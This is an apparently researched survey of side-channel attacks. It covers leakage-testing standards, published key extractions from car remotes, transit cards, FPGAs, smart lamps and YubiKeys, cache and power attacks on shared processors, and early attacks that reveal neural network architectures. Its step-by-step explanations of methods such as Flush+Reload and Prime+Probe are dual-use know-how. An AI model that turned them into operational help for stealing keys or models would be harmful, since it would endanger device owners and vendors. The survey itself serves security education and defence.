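$$t = \frac{\bar{X}_A - \bar{X}_B}{\sqrt{\dfrac{S_A^2}{N_A} + \dfrac{S_B^2}{N_B}}}$$

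The numerator is the difference between the two averages. *S* is the standard deviation of each group and *N* is its number of traces. According to Jun and Rohatgi (2013), the device fails if *t* is above +4.5 or below −4.5 at the same moment in two independent sets of traces. Goodwill and colleagues also require *t* to have the same sign in both sets.

The laboratory can also compare traces in which a particular bit is 0 with those in which it is 1. On the AES card from the first section, the averages were 116.9 and 121.9, and the standard deviations were 10.7 and 9.7. With 2,000 traces in each group, *t* has a magnitude of about 15.5, far beyond the limit of 4.5. About 170 traces in each group would be enough to reach that limit.

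The limit of 4.5 is high because a trace contains thousands of readings. By chance alone, *t* passes it about once in 100,000 readings, so a single test of 10,000 readings would wrongly fail about one harmless device in ten. Repeating the test makes a false failure extremely unlikely. The laboratory may also have to ignore the start and end of the encryption, because the device handles the message and the result there, and these differ between the groups but are not secret.

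Goodwill and colleagues tested three AES implementations and got consistent results within their six-hour target. In *Efficient side-channel testing for public key algorithms*, Jaffe, Rohatgi and Witteman (2015) report a similar procedure for RSA that takes less than 24 hours per device.

### What a pass means

The ISO/IEC 17825 standard adopted TVLA in 2016 as its only test of whether ciphers such as AES resist differential attacks. It was the first public standard to rely on leakage detection alone, and Whitnall and Oswald found serious faults in it.

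One fault of the standard is that it allows a 5% risk of a false positive, compared with about 0.001% for the original limit of 4.5. If a laboratory applied the 5% level to 1,000 independent readings and required the same result twice, a device with no leak would fail about 71% of the time. Neighbouring readings are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the 5% level is still a poor basis for rejecting a product.

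The test can also miss real leaks. Whitnall and Oswald give a formula for the total number of traces it needs:

$$N = \frac{4\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}$$

Here, *d* is the difference between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation. The *z* values come from the bell curve and depend on the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed leak. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of one hundredth of a standard deviation, a laboratory needs about 314,000 traces at the 5% significance level, or 1.1 million at the original significance level. As Whitnall and Oswald read the standard, each repetition uses about 10,000 traces at security level 3 and 100,000 at level 4, the highest. By the rule from the previous section, an attacker who predicts a single bit could exploit a difference that small with about 640,000 traces. A device could therefore pass at the highest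 security level and still reveal its key to an attacker who collects enough traces.

The 2016 standard can also miss leaks from masked cards, because its test compares averages one moment at a time, and masking defeats that comparison. A card with two shares could pass and still be open to the second-order attacks of Messerges or the Graz team. Laboratories can search for such leaks by combining readings before the *t*-test, but the 2016 standard does not require this. The second edition (ISO, 2024) updates the test methods and still offers a "push-button" approach at moderate cost.

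Goodwill and colleagues meant Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), a cheap fixed test, to show that a designer had taken sufficient care. They never promised that it would rule out every attack. A failure helps engineers because it shows when the leak occurs. A pass means much less unless the laboratory states how small a leak it could have detected. TVLA is a reasonable first check for a chip that protects money, but it cannot replace evaluators who know the design and try to break it.

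### Open measuring tools

For years, academic groups found it hard to repeat each other's measurements because they used different chips and equipment. Japan's AIST research institute and Tohoku University developed a common test board, SASEBO, and shared it with other researchers. Kocher and colleagues used the board for some of their 2011 measurements.

ChipWhisperer, which the Canadian engineer Colin O'Flynn created in the 2010s, made such equipment affordable for hobbyists. It combines a target chip, a measuring circuit and free software, and its designs are open. An ordinary oscilloscope runs on its own clock, so it must sample very fast to line up its traces. ChipWhisperer can take its timing from the target's clock, so it can use a much slower and cheaper analog-to-digital converter. A student can use it to repeat the attacks of the late 1990s at home, and it also works on commercial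 products.

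## Attacks on car keys, lamps and security keys, 2008–2024

Laboratories test bank cards before customers get them, but many cheaper products that contain secret keys don't go through this testing. The laboratories that could break these products rarely published anything. In 2008, a group led by Christof Paar at Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, began publishing attacks on devices that anyone could buy.

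### Garage doors and the KeeLoq cipher

KeeLoq is a cipher for remote controls that open garage doors and cars. The remote and the receiver share a 64-bit key and a counter. Each time the button is pressed, the remote adds one to the counter, encrypts it together with a fixed check value, and transmits the resulting 32-bit code and its own serial number. The receiver decrypts the code and opens the door if the check value is right and the counter is slightly ahead of the last one it accepted. A thief who records a code and replays it later can't open the door, because the counter has advanced.

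In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World* (2008), Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues extracted the key from remotes with correlation power analysis (CPA). The remote's chip keeps its working value in a 32-bit register and updates it 528 times per encryption, each time shifting it by one place and adding one new bit. The remote transmits the register's final content as its code. Each step backwards from there depends on one more key bit, so the attacker guesses a few bits at a time, calculates how many register bits should have flipped and compares the result with the power trace. As in Kocher's timing attack, the attacker can detect a wrong guess later and go back. *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* (Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2009) reports that six traces were enough in the best case and 30 in the worst.

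A company stores the same manufacturer key in all its receivers, which makes that key more valuable to an attacker than a cloned remote that opens one door. In a talk in 2008, Eisenbarth and Kasper explained that each remote's key is a function of its serial number and the manufacturer key. This lets a receiver learn a new remote without receiving its key by radio. But the remote broadcasts its serial number unencrypted, so an attacker who has the manufacturer key can calculate the key of any remote he overhears. Eisenbarth and colleagues needed to overhear at most two messages and never had to touch the victim's remote.

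The manufacturer key was harder to extract. Receivers run the cipher as a program on a small microcontroller, and the power traces became misaligned as the program ran, so the first attack needed about 10,000 traces. After the program's source code appeared on the internet, the group saw that the duration of one table lookup varied. This variation had probably weakened their correlations, but it also made simple power analysis (SPA) possible, and in 2009 they extracted the manufacturer key from a single trace.

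A cloned remote can also lock out the owner. The receiver accepts a counter that has jumped ahead by up to 2^15 if two consecutive codes arrive, and it ignores codes with older counter values. An attacker can therefore advance the receiver's counter so far that the owner has to press the button on the real remote up to 32,768 times before it works again.

The number of cars this exposed is uncertain. Eisenbarth and Kasper's slides list Chrysler, Fiat, Honda, Toyota and others, but cite Wikipedia and add a question mark. Their only unqualified claim about KeeLoq's use is that it was widespread in garage doors in the United States and Europe. A company changing its manufacturer key would have had to replace or reprogram receivers that customers had already installed.

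### A travel card without a supply line

In 2011 the Bochum group broke a contactless card from the chip maker NXP that was used by San Francisco's Clipper, Australia's myki and the Czech railways. The card encrypts with triple DES under a 112-bit key. It draws its power from the reader's magnetic field, which oscillates at 13.56 MHz, so it has no supply line to tap. But the strength of the field changes slightly with the card's power consumption. In *Breaking Mifare DESFire MF3ICD40*, Oswald and Paar held a probe near the card and built a small circuit that removes the 13.56 MHz wave and keeps the changes in its strength, as an AM radio does.

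The first of the card's three DES encryptions took from 6.9 to 9.1 microseconds, in steps of 0.29, which suggested that its defence was to insert up to eight dummy rounds at random. Oswald and Paar cut each trace into overlapping 1.5-microsecond pieces and calculated the frequencies in each, ignoring exactly when in the piece the signal occurred. This reduced the number of traces they needed from about 350,000 to 250,000, which they could collect in seven hours with about $3,000 of equipment.

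They also found a faster attack. Before each encryption, the card moves its key across an unprotected bus that leaks much more strongly than the encryption circuit. Templates with 4,000 traces, which took a few minutes, recovered the two tested key bytes with an average of half a bit to two bits wrong in each. Because of small differences between chips, templates from one card worked on another only for some key values.

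With the key, an attacker can read, alter or duplicate the card. NXP's *Update on MIFARE DESFire (MF3ICD40)* (2011) pointed out that the chip dated from 2002, had no security certificate and was due to go out of production at the end of 2011. NXP recommended the chip's certified successor, which the Bochum group had tried and failed to break. Two weeks later, NXP's *Frequently Asked Questions (MF3ICD40)* (2011) acknowledged that the company had continued to sell the old chip to customers who were still migrating or had decided to keep it.

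NXP also argued, fairly, that the damage depends on whether the operator gives each card a different key. If it does, an attacker working around the clock with one set of equipment could extract about 1,250 keys a year at seven hours per card, and the operator could block each copied card once it noticed the fraud. If all the cards share one key, a single seven-hour extraction compromises them all.

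### Encrypted designs for FPGAs

Many FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, lose their configuration when the power goes off. They reload it at every start from a file in a separate memory chip, and a competitor could copy that file. Xilinx, a leading maker, therefore built a decryption circuit into its FPGAs so that customers could store the file encrypted.

The Bochum group first recovered the triple-DES keys of an older family, the Virtex-II Pro. Moradi, Kasper and Paar (2012), in *Black-Box Side-Channel Attacks Highlight the Importance of Countermeasures*, then attacked the 256-bit AES keys of the Virtex-4 and Virtex-5. In both cases they had to switch the chip on only once, because a configuration file consists of many blocks encrypted under one key. A single start of the Virtex-II Pro gave them about 70,000 traces. The Register (2011) reported that the attack on the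 newer chips took up to nine hours of computing on graphics processors.

An attacker with the key can copy the design, change it or hide a malicious circuit in it. This was worrying because the customers included armed forces, as the title of Route Fifty's *Team cracks chips used in military, aerospace systems* (2011) shows. Manufacturers also find it convenient to ship the same encrypted file in every unit, which requires the same key in every unit, so an attacker who buys one unit and extracts its key has the key for the whole product line.

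Xilinx could not fix the circuit in chips it had already sold. Researchers later extended the side-channel attacks to its 7-series chips. They also found a design flaw in the 7-series and Virtex-6 that lets an attacker extract the decrypted file through the ordinary configuration interface, without measuring equipment.

### A worm for light bulbs

Philips Hue lamps are light bulbs that can receive software updates by radio. They use an AES key to decrypt each update and check that it comes from Philips. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, O'Flynn (the creator of ChipWhisperer) and colleagues extracted this key by power analysis, using equipment worth a few hundred dollars and without capturing a genuine update. The lamps all shared this key, so other people's lamps would also accept software that the team had written and signed with it.

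The lamps' radio protocol allows a controller to take over a lamp only at very close range, but a bug in the distance check let the team do it from much further away, in one demonstration from a drone about 350 metres from the building. Together, the key and the bug made a worm possible, because each infected lamp could take over its neighbours and install the same software on them.

Such a worm keeps spreading only if the lamps are close enough together. Ronen and colleagues calculated that it would reach all of a city the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometres, if the city had roughly 15,000 lamps at random locations, or about one per 84-by-84-metre square. They verified the infection on real lamps but did not release a worm, so the citywide spread has not been tested. In 2016, Philips released an update that fixed the takeover bug the worm needed to spread.

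### A certified chip in a security key

A YubiKey is a small device that people plug into a computer to sign in to websites. For each account, it creates a pair of keys, gives the website the public key and keeps the private key. At sign-in, the website sends a challenge and the YubiKey signs it with the private key. Roche (2024) showed in *EUCLEAK* how to extract a private key from the YubiKey 5 series, which uses a security chip from the German company Infineon.

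To sign a message, the chip picks a random number *k*, the nonce, and calculates

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod N$$

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a hash of the message, *r* is a number derived from *k*, and *N* is public. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* can rearrange the formula to find the private key:

$$d = r^{-1}(ks - h) \bmod N$$

If *N* = 11, *d* = 3, *k* = 7, *h* = 4 and *r* = 5, the inverse of 7 is 8, so *s* is 8 × 19 mod 11 = 9. An attacker who knows *k* multiplies 7 × 9 − 4 = 59 by 9, the inverse of 5, and gets 531. Dividing 531 by 11 leaves a remainder of 3, which is *d*.

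Infineon's chip found the inverse of *k* with Euclid's algorithm, a series of divisions with remainders. For *k* = 7, it would divide 11 by 7, then 7 by the remainder 4, then 4 by 3, then 3 by 1, with quotients 1, 1, 1 and 3. For *k* = 3, the quotients would be 3, 1 and 2. The quotients identify *k*. The time each division took depended on the numbers involved, and an electromagnetic probe above the chip picked up these differences.

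Infineon had tried to protect the nonce by first multiplying it by a random number. But this mask appears to have been only 32 bits long, compared with 256 for the nonce. Once Roche had recovered the product, finding the nonce took a few seconds.

He could not choose or read the keys on a YubiKey, so he first studied a programmable smartcard with a similar chip. He measured the card's chip while it verified signatures. Verification involves no secrets, and Infineon had left it unmasked, so he could work out every division and catalogue how each kind appeared in the measurements. The catalogue also worked on the YubiKey, even though it was a different product with another version of the software.

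Roche opened a YubiKey and recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes. He picked the six traces that looked easiest and recovered the key from five of them, with fewer than 2^28 trials each. The analysis took about 24 hours, most of it spent matching patterns by hand, and he expects automation would bring it below one hour. His basic equipment cost about €10,000. He used a better oscilloscope for the YubiKey, which added €30,000, but thinks the cheaper one would have been enough. By comparison, NinjaLab, Roche's company, published an attack on Google's Titan security key in 2021 that required about ten hours with the device.

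Infineon's software had leaked for more than 14 years and gone through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all by the same laboratory. Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of Euclid's algorithm, so evaluators who worked from a list of known attacks would not have found this one on it. But Kocher had warned in 1996 about calculations with secrets that take a varying amount of time.

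Roche reported the leak to Infineon and Yubico in April 2024. Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's software with its own and released the new version in May. It cannot update keys it has already sold, so owners of older keys can eliminate the leak only by replacing them. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* also lists three other affected Yubico product lines. Infineon had a working patch by July, with a mask as long as the nonce, but most products that contain its chips cannot receive the patch. According to NinjaLab, electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars may use the same software, but NinjaLab had not tested any.

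Roche's project took two years, with long breaks. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security firm NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks in late 2024.

### What one key opens

To clone a YubiKey, a thief has to take the device, open it, measure it and return it before the owner notices. He must repeat the measurement for each account he wants to access, and he may also need the password. The website can also check a counter that the device sends with each signature, and lock the account when the clone's counter and the original's no longer match. Roche therefore advises owners to keep using a vulnerable key rather than sign in without one, since it still protects them against phishing, which is much more common.

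An attacker can buy a KeeLoq device or a Hue lamp and measure it for as long as he likes. A trained neural network that a company installs in every camera it sells is exposed in the same way. Giving each unit its own key helps only if the master key is stored elsewhere. KeeLoq remotes had separate keys, but every receiver contained the master key needed to calculate them.

### Demonstrations and crimes

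Researchers carried out all these attacks on real products, but there is little evidence of criminal use. NXP told customers that transport operators in Taiwan and the Netherlands had caught fraudsters with altered cards, but did not say that any of them had used power analysis. In 2020, Anderson wrote in *Side Channels* that no side-channel attack on phones or other connected devices had yet grown to have a major impact.

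Criminals often have easier methods than breaking a cipher. In 2015 the security researcher Samy Kamkar presented RollJam, a device that can open most cars that use KeeLoq, according to the wiki article *KeeLoq*. When the owner presses the key's button, the device jams the radio signal and records the code. When the owner presses again, it records the second code and sends the first to the car. The first code opens the door, and the thief keeps the second, which is still valid, for later.

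The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has used the side-channel attacks. Measuring a card leaves no mark on it, and a receiver can't distinguish a cloned remote from a real one. A transport operator would probably notice thousands of forged cards in its accounts, but a garage owner whose remote was cloned would know only that someone had opened the door.

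## Attacks by software on shared processors, 2003–2022

The attacks on car keys, lamps and security keys all began with someone measuring a device at close range. Web servers seemed safe from such attacks because they were kept in locked rooms. Experts also believed that a server runs too many programs at once for anyone to time its calculations from outside.

### A web server's key over a network

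In *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (2003), Brumley and Boneh recovered a server's RSA key by timing its replies. They attacked OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encrypted web connections. OpenSSL used the Chinese remainder theorem, which defeats Kocher's variance method, so they adapted his theoretical alternative and searched directly for *q*, the smaller of the two secret prime factors.

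The time OpenSSL takes to decrypt a number *g* jumps at *q* for two reasons. After each multiplication, OpenSSL reduces the result modulo *q* by a fast method that sometimes needs an extra subtraction. The probability of this is

$$\Pr[\text{extra subtraction}] = \frac{g \bmod q}{2R}$$

where *R* is a fixed power of 2. Extra subtractions become more common as *g* approaches *q* from below. Just above *q*, the remainder is close to zero and they almost disappear, which makes decryption faster. But a small remainder also has fewer digits, and OpenSSL uses a slower method to multiply numbers of unequal length. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and either can be the larger one. The attacker only needs to detect a jump.

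The attacker finds *q* one bit at a time. Suppose *q* is 13, or 1101 in binary, and he knows only that the first bit is 1. He compares the times for 1000 (8) and 1100 (12). The times are similar because both numbers are below *q*, so he learns that the second bit is 1. He then compares 1100 (12) with 1110 (14). These times differ because *q* lies between the two numbers, so he learns that the third bit is 0. For a real key, he needs to find only the first half of the bits this way, because he can compute the rest with a known algebraic method.

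Brumley and Boneh made the jump visible by timing 400 neighbouring values for each number and repeating each measurement seven times. Recovering a 1,024-bit key requires 256 bits of *q* and two numbers per bit, so the attack took 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 decryptions and about two hours. It worked on an Apache web server half a mile away, behind three routers. Brumley and Boneh estimated that it would work on any network whose delays vary by less than a millisecond.

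A developer could easily overlook this leak. When Brumley and Boneh added six instructions that do nothing to a test program, the time difference for one bit changed sign. They therefore recommended blinding, which hides the input regardless of the program's exact timing and slows decryption by 2% to 10%. OpenSSL already offered blinding, but Apache's encryption module did not enable it. OpenSSL turned it on by default starting with version 0.9.7b.

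### How a cache reveals table lookups

An attacker who can run a program on the victim's processor can learn much more than how long the victim's computation takes. Main memory is slow, so a processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache. In the mid-2000s, reading from the fastest cache took about 0.3 nanoseconds, compared with 50 to 150 for main memory. Programs on the same processor share the cache, so one program's data can displace another's. A program can't read another's data in the cache, but it can detect that its own data have been displaced because they take longer to read.

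This is dangerous for AES because fast software versions look up results in four tables, each with 256 entries of four bytes. In the first round, the position in the table is *X* ⊕ *K*, the XOR of a message byte and a key byte. The cache loads memory in lines, typically of 64 bytes, so one line holds 16 entries. If the key byte is 67 and the message byte is 20, both in hexadecimal, the program reads entry 47, which is in the line for entries 40 to 4F. An attacker who knows the message and sees which line the program used can work out that the key byte begins with 6. Doing this for all sixteen bytes reveals 64 of the 128 key bits.

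Kelsey and colleagues mentioned the possibility of cache attacks in 1998, and Daniel Bernstein carried one out on AES in 2005. He timed whole encryptions, which take slightly longer when a table entry is missing from the cache. The timings gave him 105 key bits, and he found the rest by trying 2^23 (about 8 million) keys (Bernstein, 2005, *AES cache timing attack*). *Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES* (Mironov, 2006) reports an improved timing attack that needed only 2^13 (8,192) measurements under optimal conditions.

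Osvik, Shamir and Tromer published a more direct method in 2006, which they called Prime+Probe:

1. Fill the cache with your own data.
2. Trigger an encryption of a known message.
3. Read your own data again and time each part. A slow part means that the encryption pushed those data out, so it used that part of the cache.

The attacker times his own reads, so making every encryption take equally long does not stop him.

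One encryption reveals little, because the program reads each table 36 times in the first nine rounds and touches most of its lines. It always touches the line that the right guess predicts, but has a (15/16)^35, or about 10%, chance of missing the line that a wrong guess predicts. With perfect observation, a few dozen encryptions would therefore rule out the wrong guesses. The attacker uses the second round to find the other half of the key, where each of four equations leaves 16^4 = 65,536 combinations to test.

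Tromer, Osvik and Shamir (2009) report in *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures*, the extended version of the paper, that they recovered a full key from OpenSSL in 13 milliseconds, using 300 encryptions. They also attacked an encrypted Linux disk. A user who could write to only one file could recover the key to the whole disk with 65 milliseconds of writing (800 writes) and three seconds of analysis. Bernstein's program ran on the same disk for ten hours without detecting a signal.

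These figures come from favourable conditions. The attackers knew where the tables were in memory, and the disk used a simpler encryption mode than the recommended one. Without the tables' addresses, they needed 8,000 encryptions to attack OpenSSL, and on a Pentium 4 they needed 16,000 even with the addresses. Both numbers are still small for a program that can trigger encryptions itself.

### Renting space next to the victim

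Cloud computing gave attackers a legitimate way to run programs on the same processor as a stranger. A cloud provider divides each server into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and may rent them to different customers. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) investigated whether an attacker using Amazon's EC2 service could get a virtual machine on the same server as a chosen target's.

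"Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud" (2009) described an experiment on Amazon's EC2 cloud service that launched 20 virtual machines for each of the 15 combinations of location and machine type. The machines' internal network addresses depended on their location and type. An attacker could therefore work out a target's location and type from its address, then rent machines of the same type in the same location until one landed on the target's server. The smallest machines cost 10 cents an hour, and in some scenarios an attacker who spent a few dollars had a 40% chance of success.

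Ristenpart and colleagues could measure how busy the cache was and detect bursts of activity, which might reveal when someone was typing, but they did not extract a key. They advised providers to tell customers about the risk and give them some control over who shared their servers. Other researchers later recovered a key from a neighbouring virtual machine, but the attack worked only if the spy and the victim used the same core, one of the several processing units on a chip.

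### Flush+Reload

In 2014 Yarom and Falkner's *FLUSH+RELOAD* removed that restriction. The attack exploits shared memory. When two users run the same program, the system may save memory by storing its code only once, and the users then share the cached copy too. On the Intel processors Yarom and Falkner tested, all cores share the last level of the cache, and any program can use the `clflush` instruction to remove a line from every level.

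The attack repeats three steps:

1. **Flush.** The spy removes one line of the shared code from the cache.
2. **Wait.** The spy gives the victim time to run. If the victim uses that code, the processor loads the line into the cache again.
3. **Reload.** The spy reads the line and counts the clock cycles.

On one test machine, reading a line from the nearest cache took 44 cycles, including measurement time. The shared cache should add 22 to 39 cycles, for a total of 66 to 83. Over 98% of reads from main memory took 270 to 290 cycles, and none took fewer than 200. Yarom and Falkner therefore set a threshold of 120 cycles and took a faster read as a sign that the victim had just used the line. The spy can miss an access that happens during the reload, but a longer wait before the reload makes this less likely.

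A spy program used the method to monitor GnuPG, an encryption program, as it made RSA signatures. GnuPG squared for every bit of the secret exponent, multiplied only when the bit was 1, and reduced the result modulo a prime after each operation. Every 2,500 cycles, the spy program checked one cache line from each of the three routines. The sequence "square, reduce, square, reduce, multiply, reduce" therefore meant a 0 followed by a 1. Simple power analysis also recovers a key from the sequence of operations, but it uses power measurements instead of cache activity. One hundred rounds of checks were enough to read the bits 0110011010011.

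From one signature, the spy program recovered an average of 98.7% of the key's bits when it ran under the same operating system as the victim, and 96.7% when the two ran in separate virtual machines. When Yarom and Falkner combined pairs of signatures, the errors seldom coincided, and they concluded that two signatures would be enough to recover the key. But their machines were otherwise idle, and they made sure that the spy and the victim ran on the same physical processor, so a busy cloud server would be harder to attack.

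GnuPG's developers responded by making the software perform the multiplication for every bit and discard the result when the bit was 0. This stopped Flush+Reload, but Yarom and Falkner warned that other cache attacks would probably still work. They also advised public clouds to stop sharing memory between customers and proposed that Intel restrict clflush. Arm's processors already reserved such instructions for privileged software.

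OpenSSL's programmers had designed their RSA code to read the same cache lines regardless of the key. In *CacheBleed*, Yarom, Genkin and Heninger nevertheless recovered 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys from it after 16,000 operations. They exploited tiny delays that occur when two programs use the same part of an Intel cache at the same moment. A programmer can't rule out such delays without knowing details of the processor that its maker may not publish.

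### Spectre and Meltdown

Until 2018, processor makers could respond to side-channel attacks by telling programmers to write better cryptographic code. That was no longer enough after Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks announced that January, because they could expose any data in memory.

Both exploit the way a fast processor works ahead. When it reaches a decision in a program, it guesses the outcome and continues before it can check. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded in the meantime stay in the cache.

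In Meltdown, a program reads a byte that belongs to the operating system and immediately uses it to choose which of 256 cache lines to load. The processor blocks the forbidden read only after both steps have run. It cancels their results, but the line stays in the cache, and the attacker identifies it by timing. Spectre instead trains the processor to make wrong predictions while it runs the victim's program, which causes that program to leak its own data. Paul Kocher was lead author on the main Spectre paper.

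Anderson reports in *Side Channels* that the chip makers worked on fixes in secret for much of 2017. Intel and Arm then announced that they would redesign their processors. In the meantime, software fixes could slow some workloads by 15%. The makers' testing tools had missed the problem because they checked whether a chip gave the right answer but not how long it took. Anderson expected the redesign to take years and doubted that the makers would ever fix everything.

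### Power analysis without a probe

Intel's processors also contain power meters. The chip uses them to stay within its limits for heat and power, and until 2020 any user of a Linux computer could read them. Their main limitation is that even the fastest updates only 20,000 times a second, a thousandth of the rate of a cheap digitiser in 1999. A 3 GHz processor goes through 150,000 clock cycles between readings. Earlier researchers had tried to extract RSA keys from these readings and failed.

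In *PLATYPUS*, Lipp, Kogler and colleagues overcame this by running single instructions 10,000 times in a row. They found that different instructions used measurably different amounts of energy, and that the energy for a multiplication also varied with the Hamming weight of the number being multiplied. An older Intel chip that estimated its power consumption instead of measuring it revealed some differences between instructions but not between data values.

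PLATYPUS used correlation power analysis against AES-NI, Intel's built-in AES instructions, which need no lookup tables and so don't leak through the cache as table-based programs do. The attack recovered keys from the Linux kernel and from SGX, a protected area of Intel processors meant to keep secrets even from the operating system. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions. An attacker who controlled the operating system could also stop the protected program after each instruction and measure its power use repeatedly, which yielded an RSA key within 100 minutes.

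Lipp and colleagues told Intel about the attack in November 2019 and published a year later. According to Cyware, a security news site, Intel released updates for its processors and the Linux driver, and AMD changed its power interface. Ordinary users can no longer read the power meters. This restriction does not stop an attacker who controls the operating system, and SGX has to withstand such attackers too.

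Hertzbleed, published in 2022, showed that an attacker can learn about a processor's power consumption by measuring time, without access to power meters. A modern processor lowers its clock frequency when it uses too much power. Power consumption depends on the data being processed, so the frequency can too, and a program that always executes the same number of cycles may still take more or less time.

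The attack is slow, with a maximum rate of 10.5 bits an hour according to *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025). At that rate, extracting a 128-bit key would take about 12 hours. *THOR* also notes that the attack relied on cryptographic libraries that developers have since replaced with more secure ones. Keeping the processor's frequency constant prevents the attack, but gives up the speed and energy savings that come from varying it.

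Dizani and colleagues found a faster leak in AMX, a unit Intel added to its server processors for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. A thousand AMX multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros in the data and 39,000 with all zeros, even when the processor's clock frequency was fixed. By timing a small one-layer network for 50 minutes, the team worked out which of its 64 weights were zero. Kelsey and colleagues had exploited a similar shortcut in the cipher IDEA.

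## Neural networks become a target on small chips, 2018–2025

In 2018, five research teams reported that side channels could reveal a neural network or the data it was processing. Some of the researchers designed chips and processors, and others were cryptographic engineers who had spent years attacking ciphers.

### Why models became worth stealing

By then, a good network was expensive to produce. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) note in *CSI NN* that the best network in a leading image-recognition contest had eight layers in 2012 and 152 in 2015. A larger network has more settings for its designers to choose. Companies also trained on private data that was expensive to collect, which *Preventing Neural Network Model Exfiltration in Machine Learning Hardware Accelerators* (2018) describes as an incentive to steal the finished model. Few people could design such networks. In *How to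 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, Hong and Davinroy (2020) quote an estimate by Google's Jeff Dean that only tens or hundreds of thousands had the training.

A thief could also use a stolen model against its owner. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Operating in the Presence of Cache*, give the example of an antivirus program that detects malware with a neural network. An attacker who tests many samples on the victim's computer risks being noticed. If he learns the network's architecture instead, he can train a similar one on his own computer and adjust his malware until it evades detection.

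Cryptographic engineers had another reason to be interested, because EMVCo, the payment industry's standards body, had begun to require deep learning in security evaluations. Testing laboratories were therefore training networks to attack cards and keeping those networks secret. According to Batina and colleagues, someone who extracted such a network could also use it to attack cards.

Lejla Batina, Shivam Bhasin and Stjepan Picek had all worked on side-channel attacks against ciphers before they wrote *CSI NN* with a fourth researcher. They used the same probes, leakage models and statistics on neural networks. Yuval Yarom, who helped invent Flush+Reload, first contributed through Mastik, his cache-attack toolkit, which Hong and colleagues used. He later joined Batina in attacking networks on GPUs.

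### The first attacks on accelerators

An accelerator is a chip or circuit that speeds up neural-network arithmetic. A large network doesn't fit inside it, so the accelerator reads weights and intermediate results from a separate memory and writes new results back. In 2018 Hua and colleagues considered an attacker who can watch this traffic. Encryption hides the data, but the attacker still sees which addresses the accelerator uses and when. When the accelerator starts to read addresses it has just written, a new layer has begun, and the number of addresses shows the layer's size.

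Several architectures usually fit the observed sizes, so the attacker trains each one briefly and keeps the most accurate. For the SqueezeNet network, three passes through the training data were enough to separate good candidates from bad ones, while full training took about 70.

Some accelerators save time by not writing zeros to memory, which leaks information about the weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies its input by 0.5, adds a bias of −1 and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Its output stays at zero until the input passes 2. An attacker who raises the input step by step sees an extra write just above 2 and learns that the bias is −2 times the weight.

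This attacker needs unusual access. Batina and colleagues point out that Hua's team made its observations through a hidden circuit added to the hardware and also needed the original training data.

Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *I Know What You See*, tried to recover the user's data instead of the model. They built an accelerator on an FPGA and recorded its power consumption as it processed handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The circuit slides a small window across the image, one pixel per clock cycle. Where the background is plain, the values in the window stay the same, so few bits flip and the chip draws little power. The low-power cycles therefore show which pixels are background, and the remaining pixels form a silhouette of the digit.

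The team tested the silhouettes on a separate network that recognises 99.2% of ordinary MNIST digits. It recognised 81.6% of the silhouettes when the accelerator used a 3-by-3 window. With a 5-by-5 window, the silhouettes were thicker and the rate fell to 64.6%. Each silhouette required only one trace.

An attacker who can first run his own pictures through the accelerator can do better by building templates. With a 3-by-3 window, the power in one cycle depends on 12 pixels, which have 256^12, or about 8 × 10^28, possible combinations. Wei and colleagues recorded only the combinations that occurred in 300 sample digits and searched these for the closest matches to the victim's measurements. Each pixel is in the window for several cycles, so they chose matches that agreed on its value. The separate network recognised 89.8% of the 200 digits they recovered this way, but only 15% when they averaged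 all the matches instead.

The handwritten digits were an easy case because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white, and because the templates came from the same collection as the targets. The team also recovered the outline of a breast and some of its shading from a mammogram. The method depends on the sliding-window circuit, which is common in FPGA designs but not in GPUs.

### How timing reveals the activation function

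Batina and colleagues attacked neural network software on two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3, a type common in wearable devices and surveillance cameras. They opened the chip's package and held a small electromagnetic (EM) probe above it. They assumed an attacker who could choose the network's inputs but knew nothing about its architecture, weights or training data.

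They first identified the activation function from among ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and softmax. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Tanh has a similar shape but ranges from −1 to 1. Softmax turns the scores of the last layer into probabilities. The table shows how long each function took on the 8-bit chip in 2,000 measurements with random inputs.

| Activation function | Shortest (microseconds) | Longest | Average |
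|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Tanh | 52 | 211 | 185 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 222 | 189 |
| Softmax | 724 | 877 | 814 |

The activation function ReLU is fast because it only checks whether a number is negative. Others, such as sigmoid and tanh, need exponentials, and the time the software takes to compute them depends on the input. Sigmoid and tanh take similar times on average, but an attacker can tell them apart by plotting time against input, because the pattern for tanh is more symmetrical around zero.

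### Counting neurons and finding layers

Multiplications and activation functions look so different in an EM trace that an attacker can count the neurons of a small network by eye. One network that Batina and colleagues tested had four hidden layers (those between the input and the output), with 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons. For each neuron in the last hidden layer, the trace shows 20 multiplications, one for each neuron in the previous layer, followed by the activation function, ReLU. This pattern appears 50 times.

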